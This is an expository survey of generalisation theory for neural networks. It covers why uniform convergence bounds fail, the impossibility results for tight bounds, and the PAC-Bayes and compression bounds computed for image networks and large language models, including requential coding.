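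These runs updated the weights after each example. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the reversal does not always occur. Older bounds based on the number of weights are vacuous, but they do fall as n grows.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested such quantities more broadly in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 image networks and compared more than 40 measures that were supposed to track generalisation. Some measures were promising, and others failed surprisingly. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst cases instead of averages. Each of their 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of training-set size, which again suggests that the reversal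 on MNIST depends on how the networks are trained.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter wanted to know whether any proof based on uniform convergence could give a better bound, so they built a case simple enough to solve exactly.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is very large. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it always determines the label. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label, so the squared length of the noise part is about 32.

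The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum. The weights start at zero, and one gradient step sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu, which points in exactly the right direction, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each with a plus or minus sign.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier's score for the right answer is then made up as follows:

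| Data | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | +4 | about +32 | about +36 |
| Fresh examples | +4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about +4 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | +4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The signal always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The noise weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, so on a training example that copy contributes the noise's squared length, 32. The noise in a fresh example is unrelated to all 1,000 stored copies, so its products with them nearly cancel, leaving a random number with a standard deviation of 32 × √(1,000/1,000,000), about 1. The classifier gets a fresh example wrong only if this number is below −4, which happens for about one fresh example in 26,000.

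The last row shows the "bad" sample, which keeps each training example's signal and label but reverses the sign of every noise coordinate. The stored copy of the original noise now pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, so it gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

### Why the bound must be close to 100%

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely to be drawn as the original. It is unusual only in its relation to this classifier. A classifier trained on other data would label nearly all of it correctly.

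A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits how far the error on the sample can be above the test error as well as below it. Nagarajan and Kolter make this as easy as possible by including in the class only classifiers that the gradient step actually produces. Suppose the bound has to hold with 75% probability:

1. The bound may ignore up to 25% of all possible samples. The class then needs to contain only the classifiers learned from the samples that remain.
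2. Reversing the noise does not change a sample's probability. So for at most 25% of samples is the reversed version among those ignored, and at least 50% of samples remain together with their reversed versions.
3. For nearly every sample, the learned classifier has a tiny test error and gets the whole reversed sample wrong. Some of the samples from step 2 must therefore have this property as well.
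4. Take one such sample. Its classifier is in the class and its reversed version is not ignored, so the bound must cover the difference between a test error of about 0.004% and a sample error of 100%.

The bound is therefore at least 99.996%, even when every classifier in the class has a test error of about 0.004%. In general, if the test error is at most ε, the bound is at least 1 − ε. Removing more classifiers would not help, because the class would then leave out some that training produces, and the bound would no longer apply to them.

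The standard Rademacher bound for linear classifiers has the same problem. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin times √n. Here the weight vector's length is about 6√n, the inputs' length is about 5.7, and the margin is about 36. The bound is therefore 94% before constant factors, and it stays there as n grows, provided that D grows too.

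The theorem does not contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that a fixed classifier has a similar error on nearly every sample. Each classifier's bad sample is one of its rare exceptions, but the exceptions differ between classifiers and together cover nearly all samples. A uniform bound may ignore only one small set of samples, the same set for every classifier.

### Two hyperspheres

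Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a neural network trained in the usual way, on data without noise coordinates. The inputs were points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on.

The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 rectified linear (ReLU) units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It had about 100 million weights and was trained on sets of 4,096 to 65,536 points, until 99% of the points had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points, and was about a quarter as large with 65,536 points as with 4,096.

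To make the bad sample, the researchers moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The points on each sphere are evenly spread, so the new sample again has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified essentially all of it at every training-set size. The four-step argument then applies as before, except that the classifier's failure on the bad sample is measured rather than proved.

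In two-dimensional slices of the input space, the region that the network labels "inner" bulges past the outer sphere near a training point on the inner sphere, and the boundary dips inside the inner sphere near a training point on the outer one. Between random test points, the boundary mostly stays between the spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities occupy so little of the input space that they hardly affect test error.

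The effect depends on the set-up. In the Locus Lab post, Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the network would probably classify the moved points correctly if the spheres were far apart, training stopped early, or there were enough data. They argue that practical bounds use far less information about the distribution than their idealised one, so the irregularities would probably make those bounds larger even when they do not reach the other sphere. This is plausible, but they have not proved it.

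### What the result excludes

In these examples, the theorem rules out every two-sided bound that gives one number for a fixed class, however small the class. It also rules out bounds that give each network its own number, such as the Bartlett bound. If such a bound holds for all networks at once and in both directions, the number for a given classifier must also cover its error on the reversed sample. The Occam bound has the same problem, because Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions. Its penalty for the linear classifier must therefore be close to 100% or higher, as expected, since a million random noise weights have no short description. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far test error exceeds training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the proofs of these bounds rely on two-sided statements and that the bounds are also nearly vacuous here.

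Even when uniform convergence fails, held-out data still give an accurate estimate of the test error. A bound can also apply to a modified classifier. Deleting the noise weights, for example, leaves only a few signal weights, and even a simple bound on those is small. The informative PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for neural networks likewise apply to modified networks. The theorem doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and it doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails for any network trained on real photographs.

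*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes the result differently, stating that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. That is closer to the lesson of the 2016 experiment. The 2019 result was surprising because the class in its proof contains only classifiers with very low test error.

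### One-sided bounds

Uniform convergence fails here because the classifier's error on the bad sample is much higher than its test error. A gap in this direction hardly matters in practice, where people worry that test error will be the higher of the two. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error exceeds training error, could hold despite the bad sample. The Locus Lab post acknowledges that one-sided bounds work in all of the paper's examples, but adds that the existing tools for proving uniform convergence are two-sided.

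*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that one-sided bounds can fail too, under the slightly stronger requirement that a bound work for more than one possible true rule. This requirement is reasonable because people who design bounds normally don't know the true rule in advance. Two opposite rules are enough for the bounds to fail.

In the linear example, suppose we reverse the signal in a training sample but leave the noise unchanged, as if the opposite rule were true. A classifier trained on this altered sample stores the same noise, but its signal weights point the other way. On the original sample, its score for the right answer is −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no mistakes. On fresh data that follow the original rule, its score is about −4, so it is nearly always wrong. Any class that is useful under both rules has to contain this classifier,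 whose error on fresh data exceeds its error on the original sample by almost 100 percentage points.

Glasgow and colleagues also prove that some classifiers generalise in this situation. They study classifiers whose smallest training margin is close to the largest possible for weights of a fixed size. In a linear problem like the one above, suppose the best pure signal classifier has a margin of 1 and a pure memoriser has a margin of 2. The largest possible margin is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, which only a mixture of the two reaches. If the noise in a fresh example is weak enough, the memorised part has little effect and the mixture generalises. The pure memoriser has 89% of the largest margin but does no better than chance on fresh data.

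Ordinary margin bounds change gradually with the margin, so they can't capture such an abrupt difference. The new bounds can, because they apply only when the margin is very close to the maximum. Glasgow and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, so the result isn't limited to linear classifiers. But their network doesn't use standard ReLU units, for which the range where uniform convergence fails and large-margin networks still generalise disappears. Gradient descent also may not find a network with nearly the largest margin.

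### Uniform convergence for a nearby classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the theorem but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They introduce a second classifier, the surrogate, which behaves much like the learned one but depends less on the details of the training data. The learned classifier's generalisation gap is exactly the sum of three terms:

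- how much higher its test error is than the surrogate's
- the surrogate's own generalisation gap
- how much higher the surrogate's training error is than its own

Uniform convergence only has to limit the second term.

In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and its mirror image is the same string with every bit flipped. The learned classifier is wrong only on the mirror images of its training inputs. With 1,000 training examples of 40 bits each, its test error is below one in a billion. But the set of those mirror images is as likely to be drawn as the training set itself, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so uniform convergence fails as it does for the linear classifier.

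The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with new random bits each time it makes a prediction. It still misclassifies some mirror images, but which ones changes from one prediction to the next, so it doesn't consistently fail on any fixed sample. Its average test error is the same as the learned classifier's. With k = 20, Negrea and colleagues' formula bounds the learned classifier's average generalisation gap at about 0.7%.

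The surrogate has to be chosen with care, because one that does not depend on the data has a generalisation gap of zero on average, but the other two terms then restate the original problem. In the bit-string example, the test error was also easy to calculate directly, so we learn nothing new about that classifier from the bound. Negrea and colleagues also apply the approach to linear regression with more coefficients than examples, using a surrogate trained on labels without random errors. They recover a result close to one that others had already proved. These examples show that the approach can work, but neither involves a deep network.

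### Bounds over the weights that training visits

A third response lets the class itself depend on the training sample. Training passes through a long sequence of weight settings and never comes near most of the others. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds that cover only the settings on this path. Most of them have roughly the form

gap ≤ √( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n )

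without constants. One measure of complexity joins all the points on the path with the shortest possible tree and adds up its branches, or a power of their lengths. Points that lie close together then contribute little.

The second term is needed because the path was not fixed before the data arrived. It measures how much the path reveals about the training sample. Leroux and colleagues report that nobody can calculate it for the training methods used in practice.

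In 2026, Tuci and co-workers replaced this term with a stability assumption about the losses along the whole path. Their bound is proportional to the cube root of a stability constant. If this constant falls as 1/n and nothing else changes, a thousand times as much data reduces the bound to a tenth. Someone still has to show that a real network is stable enough.

A stability argument can succeed for the linear example. Replacing one training example with another lowers the score on the original from about 36 to about 4, but the classifier still almost always labels it correctly. Errors on examples left out of training are therefore rare, and they are a fair guide to test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. However, *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* describes the success of stability arguments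 for deep networks as limited so far.

### Can any bound be tight everywhere?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They prove that, with too little data, no bound that depends only on the training sample, the learned rule and the class of rules can be uniformly tight. This holds however the bound is proved, so the result also applies to one-sided bounds.

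To see why, take a class that can label 100,000 inputs in every possible way, and a training sample of 50,000. Suppose the learned rule h fits the sample perfectly. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The learner always returns h when h fits the data, and h happens to be the true rule. The test error is 0%.
- The learner picked h at random from all the rules that fit, and the true rule is another of them. h is then wrong on about half of the inputs outside the sample, for a test error of at least about 25%.

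The sample and the rule are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and in one case it must be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points. Gastpar and colleagues show that any such bound that is accurate for learners of the first kind is inaccurate in roughly half of all combinations of a learner and a true rule of the second kind.

Knowing the learning algorithm helps in estimating its test error, but the estimate can still be poor. Gastpar and colleagues consider a version of parity functions with 11 possible labels, in which any two different functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The algorithm is biased towards certain functions and returns one of them whenever one fits the data. Its test error is therefore 0% if it returns the true function and 91% otherwise. The researchers prove that, on average over a suitable range of true functions, no method of estimating this error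 comes within 45 percentage points of it more than about 60% of the time, even with complete knowledge of the algorithm. Guessing 0% or 91% at random succeeds half the time.

These results cover every kind of bound, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 theorem covers only uniform convergence. But these results require the bound to be accurate for many distributions at once, while the 2019 theorem needs only one distribution. They therefore don't rule out a tight bound for a particular network trained on a particular kind of data. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledge that some researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, since one can check how tight a bound is for a given trained network.

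A sequel by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, studies which algorithms avoid the problem. It also proves another negative result, for learners that return a rule from a favoured set whenever one fits the training data. For a suitable favoured set and range of tasks, every estimate of such a learner's test error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/6. The result covers only training samples no larger than a tenth of the square root of the VC dimension, which is 100 examples for a class of VC dimension one million. The question remains open for sample sizes between the square root and the VC dimension.

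Gastpar and colleagues show that a tight bound does exist for any algorithm that is stable enough on the distributions in question. They also relate the existence of a tight bound to how much the test error can vary once the training sample is known. With the 11-label functions, the test error can still be either 0% or 91%.

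## Compression bounds that give real numbers for large networks

No bound can be close to the true test error for every learner and every distribution, but researchers can still calculate a bound for one trained network and compare it with the measured error. Most of the informative results for large networks come from PAC-Bayes bounds. Since 2018, researchers have made these bounds small mainly by compressing the network.

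### The PAC-Bayes bound

The Occam bound limits the test error of a single hypothesis. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average test error of a randomised classifier, which draws a new hypothesis from a distribution Q every time it makes a prediction. The user fixes the prior P before seeing the training sample and may choose Q afterwards. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

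test error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where both errors are averages over hypotheses drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses to which P gave little weight.

If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). With the prior P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), the divergence equals K(h) · ln 2, and the formula becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger last term. For 50,000 examples, that term is larger by 6.1 nats, which has the same effect as making the description about 9 bits longer.

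Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, apply this special case to prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. Each prompt is a hypothesis, and its prior weight is the probability that a language model assigns to its text. Given a short introduction to the task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats, or 25 bits. Using at most 160 labelled comments, they show with 90% confidence that the prompt's test error is at most 46.8%. The measured test error was 11.2%.

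For a neural network, spreading Q over many settings of the weights can take far fewer bits than specifying one setting. Suppose the prior for a weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value from 0.25 to 0.5. A Q that is uniform over this interval covers one-eighth of the range, so the divergence is ln 8, or 3 bits. Writing the weight down in full would take 32 bits. If the network worked only within an interval one-millionth as wide as the range, the divergence would be about 20 bits. The bound is therefore smaller for networks in flat regions, where many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well.

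### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Langford and Caruana calculated bounds of this kind around 2002 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks with millions of weights, trained on tens of thousands of MNIST digits that they had divided into two classes. They worked as follows:

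1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Place a Gaussian distribution around each trained weight. Together these distributions form Q.
3. Use gradient descent again to adjust the centres and widths of the distributions, this time minimising the PAC-Bayes bound itself. Weights that hardly affect the answers can get wide distributions, which lowers the divergence.
4. Use another Gaussian as the prior, with its centre fixed in advance and its width chosen from a fixed list. A union bound pays for the choice of width.

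The resulting bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%, compared with 50% for guessing. Bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous for this dataset even when the first layer has only 72 units. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls the result a milestone, because earlier techniques had not seemed to give tight bounds for deep networks. Held-out data gave a much lower bound of about 3%. The PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the randomised network, not to the network from step 1.

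Zhou and co-workers moved to larger networks in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) by compressing the networks and using the length of the compressed file in the bound. Lotfi and co-workers improved the results in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). Their method trains only a short list of numbers that determines all the weights. Goldblum and colleagues later used this method to compress labels.

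| Dataset | Zhou and co-workers: file size | Bound | Lotfi and co-workers: file size | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 6.23 KB | 46% | 0.38 KB | 11.55% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 358 KB | 96.5% | 46.3 KB | 94.1% |

Both ImageNet bounds are informative, but they are only slightly below the 99.9% error that guessing gives. For a 46.3-kilobyte file and 1.28 million training photographs, the Occam formula gives a penalty of about 32 percentage points, so most of the 94.1% bound must come from errors on the training set. Compressing the network appears to have lost much of the accuracy that the bound was meant to explain.

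Goldblum and colleagues tested whether such bounds depend on matching the network to the data. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring columns in a table have no such relation. The compression bounds still nearly matched the test errors. Networks designed for one kind of data can evidently find short rules in another, at least in tables like these.

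### Adapting the bound to text

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the average of ln(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The bounds above need a loss with an upper limit, but ln(1/q) has none. The usual remedy, prediction smoothing, mixes the model's probabilities with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, every token's probability is at least 0.1/50,257, so the loss never exceeds 13.13 nats. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats.

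The bounds also require independent examples, and successive tokens are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts each document as one example. It gives the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion weights, and shows that larger models had better bounds. However, a training set contains far fewer documents than tokens, so the compressed model had to be extremely small. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the necessary compression is more than a hundredfold and severely harms the model's performance.

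A follow-up by Lotfi and co-workers, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts every token as a data point instead. For a fixed model, it compares the actual loss at each position in the training text with the average loss over all the tokens that could have come next. The expected difference is zero whatever text came before, so positive and negative differences tend to cancel over a long text even though the tokens depend on one another. The running total of these differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it is likely to stray from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent coin tosses. With so many more data points, mild compression is enough, and the bounds cover models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

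But the guarantee now limits a different quantity, the average loss if someone redrew each next token while keeping the training text before it. The loss on entirely new documents could be higher. Finzi and colleagues, who use the same approach, say the relation between the two losses still needs to be understood.

### The penalty at four bits and at one bit per weight

Finzi and colleagues study models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Earlier work had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, which is why they call such models compute-optimal. Their bound is

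test loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C + rounding loss

where the test loss is the token-by-token quantity just described, and

- C is the compressed size of the model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term for the failure probability
- V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary
- Σ measures how much the loss on individual tokens varies around the value that the model's own probabilities predict
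- √2 · √C pays for prediction smoothing
- the rounding loss is the increase in training loss when the weights are rounded to a few bits each

For 4 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight, V = 50,257 and a Σ of 0.3, roughly the value that Finzi and colleagues measured for their larger models, the terms are:

- C = 4 × 0.693 / 20 = 0.139 nats per token
- C · ln V = 0.139 × 10.82 = 1.50 nats
- (0.3 + 1.41) × √0.139 = 0.64 nats

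The penalty is therefore about 2.1 nats per token before the rounding loss. If someone could compress the same model to 1 bit per weight, C would fall to 0.035 and the two terms would fall to 0.38 and 0.32, giving a penalty of about 0.7 nats per token.

Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so both results are informative. In an illustration by Finzi and colleagues, the training loss is about 2 nats and the rounding loss about 0.1. At 4 bits per weight, the bound on the test loss is then about 4.2 nats. A loss of 2 nats means the correct token gets a probability of 13.5% (as a geometric mean), compared with 1.5% at 4.2 nats and 0.002% under uniform guessing.

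The largest term in this bound is proportional to C and equals 1.50 nats at 4 bits per weight. The corresponding term in the earlier token bound, about √(C/2) · ln V, would be 2.85 nats. The improvement comes from replacing Azuma's inequality with a new version of Freedman's. Azuma's inequality allows for the largest possible fluctuation at every token, while the new one uses the variation measured on the training text, which is usually much smaller for a good model.

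Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, after rounding the weights to 4 bits each. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed. As model size increased, the bound improved, and the training loss, Σ and the rounding loss all fell. The main term stayed the same because the number of bits per weight and the number of tokens per weight didn't change. With this method, then, the penalty can't shrink towards zero as models grow unless larger models need fewer bits per weight.

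Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information each model had absorbed from its training data by comparing its loss during training with its final loss. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so larger models had absorbed less information per weight by this measure. For the Pythia models, the estimate was larger than the model's size at 4 bits per weight, but the trends suggested that it would fall below that size somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights. However, the estimate is the difference between two code lengths, not the length of a code that can be decoded, so it doesn't provide the valid code that the bound requires.

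### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a code. The code modifies an older method called prequential coding, in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the model's current probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their models on that batch. They repeat this with each new batch until the receiver has the finished model.

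This code is long because it also gives the receiver an exact copy of the training data, including every unpredictable detail. At 20 tokens per weight and an average loss of 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token, it takes about 87 bits per weight, compared with 32 bits to store the weights directly.

Requential coding trains the model on text that it generates itself, so the sender only has to say which text to use:

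1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model, called the student, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a long numbered list of candidate batches. Because they share the seed, both sides can generate the same list.
3. The sender also has a teacher, usually a model of the same design that is learning from real data. The sender picks one candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
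4. The sender transmits only the candidate's number.
5. Both sides train the student on the chosen batch and move on to the next one.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If D is the divergence between teacher and student for the whole batch, in bits, each step costs on average at most

D + 2 · log₂(1 + D) + 5.21 bits

Suppose a batch is a sequence of 1,000 coin tosses, the student gives heads a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives it 75%. The divergence is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.189 bits per toss, or 189 for the batch. With the extra terms, requential coding takes about 209 bits for this step. Prequential coding with the same student would take 1,000 bits to send a particular sequence of tosses. The length of the requential code depends on how much the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's, so if the teacher also gave heads a probability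 of 50%, it would fall to about 5 bits, while the prequential code would still take 1,000.

Nobody sends models this way. In the coin example, the sender would have to search through roughly 2¹⁸⁹ candidates. To find the length of the code, Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the bits that sending each batch would take. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They can skip the search because the generalisation bound requires only that a code of this length exists. The formula gives average lengths, so they also prove that the actual length is unlikely to be much greater in typical training runs.

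In tests on two text collections and one image collection, using models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code length per token was ten to a hundred times shorter than with prequential coding. For compute-optimal language models, the code took about 1 bit per weight. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight with random strings, which suggests that these models use much less than their full capacity.

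Larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones with the same loss, over a hundredfold range of sizes. The same was true of ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer selections to reach a given loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that decoding a larger model also takes more computation, and that the smaller models might compress further if their codes could use as much. The code lengths are also only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, so the result doesn't prove that the larger models' complexity is lower.

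With the new code length, Finzi and colleagues obtained a tighter bound than rounding to 4 bits per weight would give, even if the rounding caused no loss of accuracy. The bound also tightened as compute-optimal models grew, because the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size. If this trend continued indefinitely, the penalty would fall to zero. That is an extrapolation, but the measured part of the trend is based on a valid code, unlike the earlier estimate.

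The bound also rises when a model overfits. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass. After that, the penalty for the model's growing code length rose faster than the training loss fell. By contrast, rounding every weight to 4 bits would give the same code length after one pass as after ten.

After training on 5 billion tokens, a model's code was very short if the data were random strings or endless repetition, longer for images, and longest for text. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, but a model can learn almost nothing from it that helps predict the next string.

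### Bounds for unmodified networks

Each of these guarantees applies to an altered model and doesn't automatically hold for the original. Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a randomised network, Finzi and colleagues' to a rounded and smoothed one, and Qiu and colleagues' to the student rather than the teacher that learned from real data.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds of 30% to 56% for 30 unaltered ImageNet networks, some with over 600 million weights. Than and Phan divide the possible inputs into 200 regions and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a penalty calculated from these counts. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the best division gives a bound of 30.0%.

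The random-label test gives a reason to doubt these figures. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training data and places no condition on the labels. The penalty depends on the regions and the counts but not on the network, and with the best division it is about 26.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on random ImageNet labels to a training error of 4.8%. The same penalty would put its test error at no more than about 31%, but the test error was 99.9%. Unless some unstated condition excludes this case, the theorem can't hold for networks trained on the data used in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues criticise the bound for a different reason. On CIFAR-10, they used this method to calculate an error bound of 90.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

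Their own method, like that of Negrea and colleagues, uses a surrogate. Here the surrogate is a second network for which a good bound is available. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

test error of the original ≤ test error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, which are usually the expensive part. For an image network with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, the bounds at 99% confidence depended strongly on the choice of surrogate:

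| Surrogate | Bound for the original network |
|---|---|
| network trained on a random part of the data | 17.4% |
| randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28.1% |
| compressed network | 35.1% |
| network trained on examples selected by an algorithm called Pick-To-Learn | 57.1% |

Bazinet and colleagues trained most of the compressed surrogate on half of the training photographs. They then fitted an addition of about 0.03 kilobytes on other photographs and calculated the bound from those. They note that the addition improved the network only slightly, if at all. So nearly all the learning came from photographs that the bound doesn't use, and the rest served almost as a held-out test set. The best result in the table comes from an ordinary held-out bound for the surrogate. These are valid guarantees for an unaltered network, but they don't explain how a network can learn from a set of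 photographs without overfitting to it.

The same comparison can be made between a compressed network and its original. For two language models that classified product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed a bound of about 2% on how often each model disagreed with a version of itself rounded to 4 bits per weight. The rounded models were still too large for an informative compression bound of their own.

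Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B unchanged and measure their internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their penalty depends on how many features the model uses across a held-out dataset, and it becomes informative at about 50,000 held-out samples. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound from the same data, but argue that theirs gives more insight into the model's structure. The feature count accounts only for the choice of features, so a small count doesn't by itself explain why the original training generalised.

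### Certificate or explanation

Held-out data is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know a network's test error. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% confidence that the test error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, whatever the network's size. No compression bound for a large network comes close to this. Dziugaite and Roy's experiment shows a typical gap, with a test error of 3% and a bound of 16–22%. A compression bound does, however, allow all the data to be used for training.

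A bound is "non-vacuous" if it is better than random guessing, which is a weak requirement. An error bound of 94.1% on ImageNet meets it, as does any bound below 10.8 nats for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Even a table of token frequencies, which ignores the preceding text, has a lower loss than uniform guessing. The guarantees also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't cover a user whose questions come from a different one. A low next-token loss also doesn't guarantee that a long generated answer will be good.

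Compression bounds are therefore mainly useful as explanations. A held-out test can establish that a network generalises, but it works the same way whatever the network's structure, so it doesn't explain why. A compression bound shows that a short description and a low training loss are together enough for a network to generalise. Networks that have memorised random labels lack this combination. A network with more weights than examples therefore doesn't have to overfit, contrary to an old objection.

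Establishing that that property is the actual cause is harder. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, argue that a tight bound can still give the wrong explanation. They trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The test errors differed greatly, but a widely used PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value for all three. They also found that the complexity term in the 2022 compression bounds of Lotfi and co-workers stayed almost flat as the training set grew. In that case the penalty falls mainly because the formula divides by the number of examples, which would happen for easy and hard data alike.

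One PAC-Bayes bound did better in their tests. Imagine setting all of a network's weights at random, and let p be the probability that the resulting network fits every training label. Take these random networks as the prior, and let Q be the same distribution restricted to the networks that fit. The divergence is then ln(1/p). For a training error of zero, the version of the theorem that Dziugaite and Roy use gives

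test error ≤ 1 − exp( −(ln(1/p) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

With 10,000 examples and p = e^(−1000), the bound on the error rate is 9.6% at 99% confidence. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 examples yes or no, and their probabilities add up to 1, so for random labels p is almost never much above 2^(−10,000). The bound is then about 50%, which matches the true error rate.

Zhang and Louis found that this bound rose steadily as they corrupted more labels and that it ranked the three datasets correctly. However, they estimate p with an approximation that ignores how training changes a network's internal features. The bound also applies to random networks that happen to fit the data, and ordinary training may produce different ones.

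Even the newest compression bounds do not explain why trained networks have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape. Requential coding measures complexity more accurately but has the same limitation. The theorems would still hold if training had produced networks that needed 30 bits per weight, but the bounds would be vacuous.

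## Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Simplicity bias is one proposed explanation for why trained networks are compressible. The hypothesis is that, among the functions that fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn those with short descriptions. If this is true, Kolmogorov complexity would help explain how practical networks behave. Most of the direct evidence comes from networks so small that researchers can list the functions they compute.

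### Networks with random weights

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines which functions a network computes before any training. The network has seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output bit. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so each function is a table of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such tables, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can represent almost all of them.

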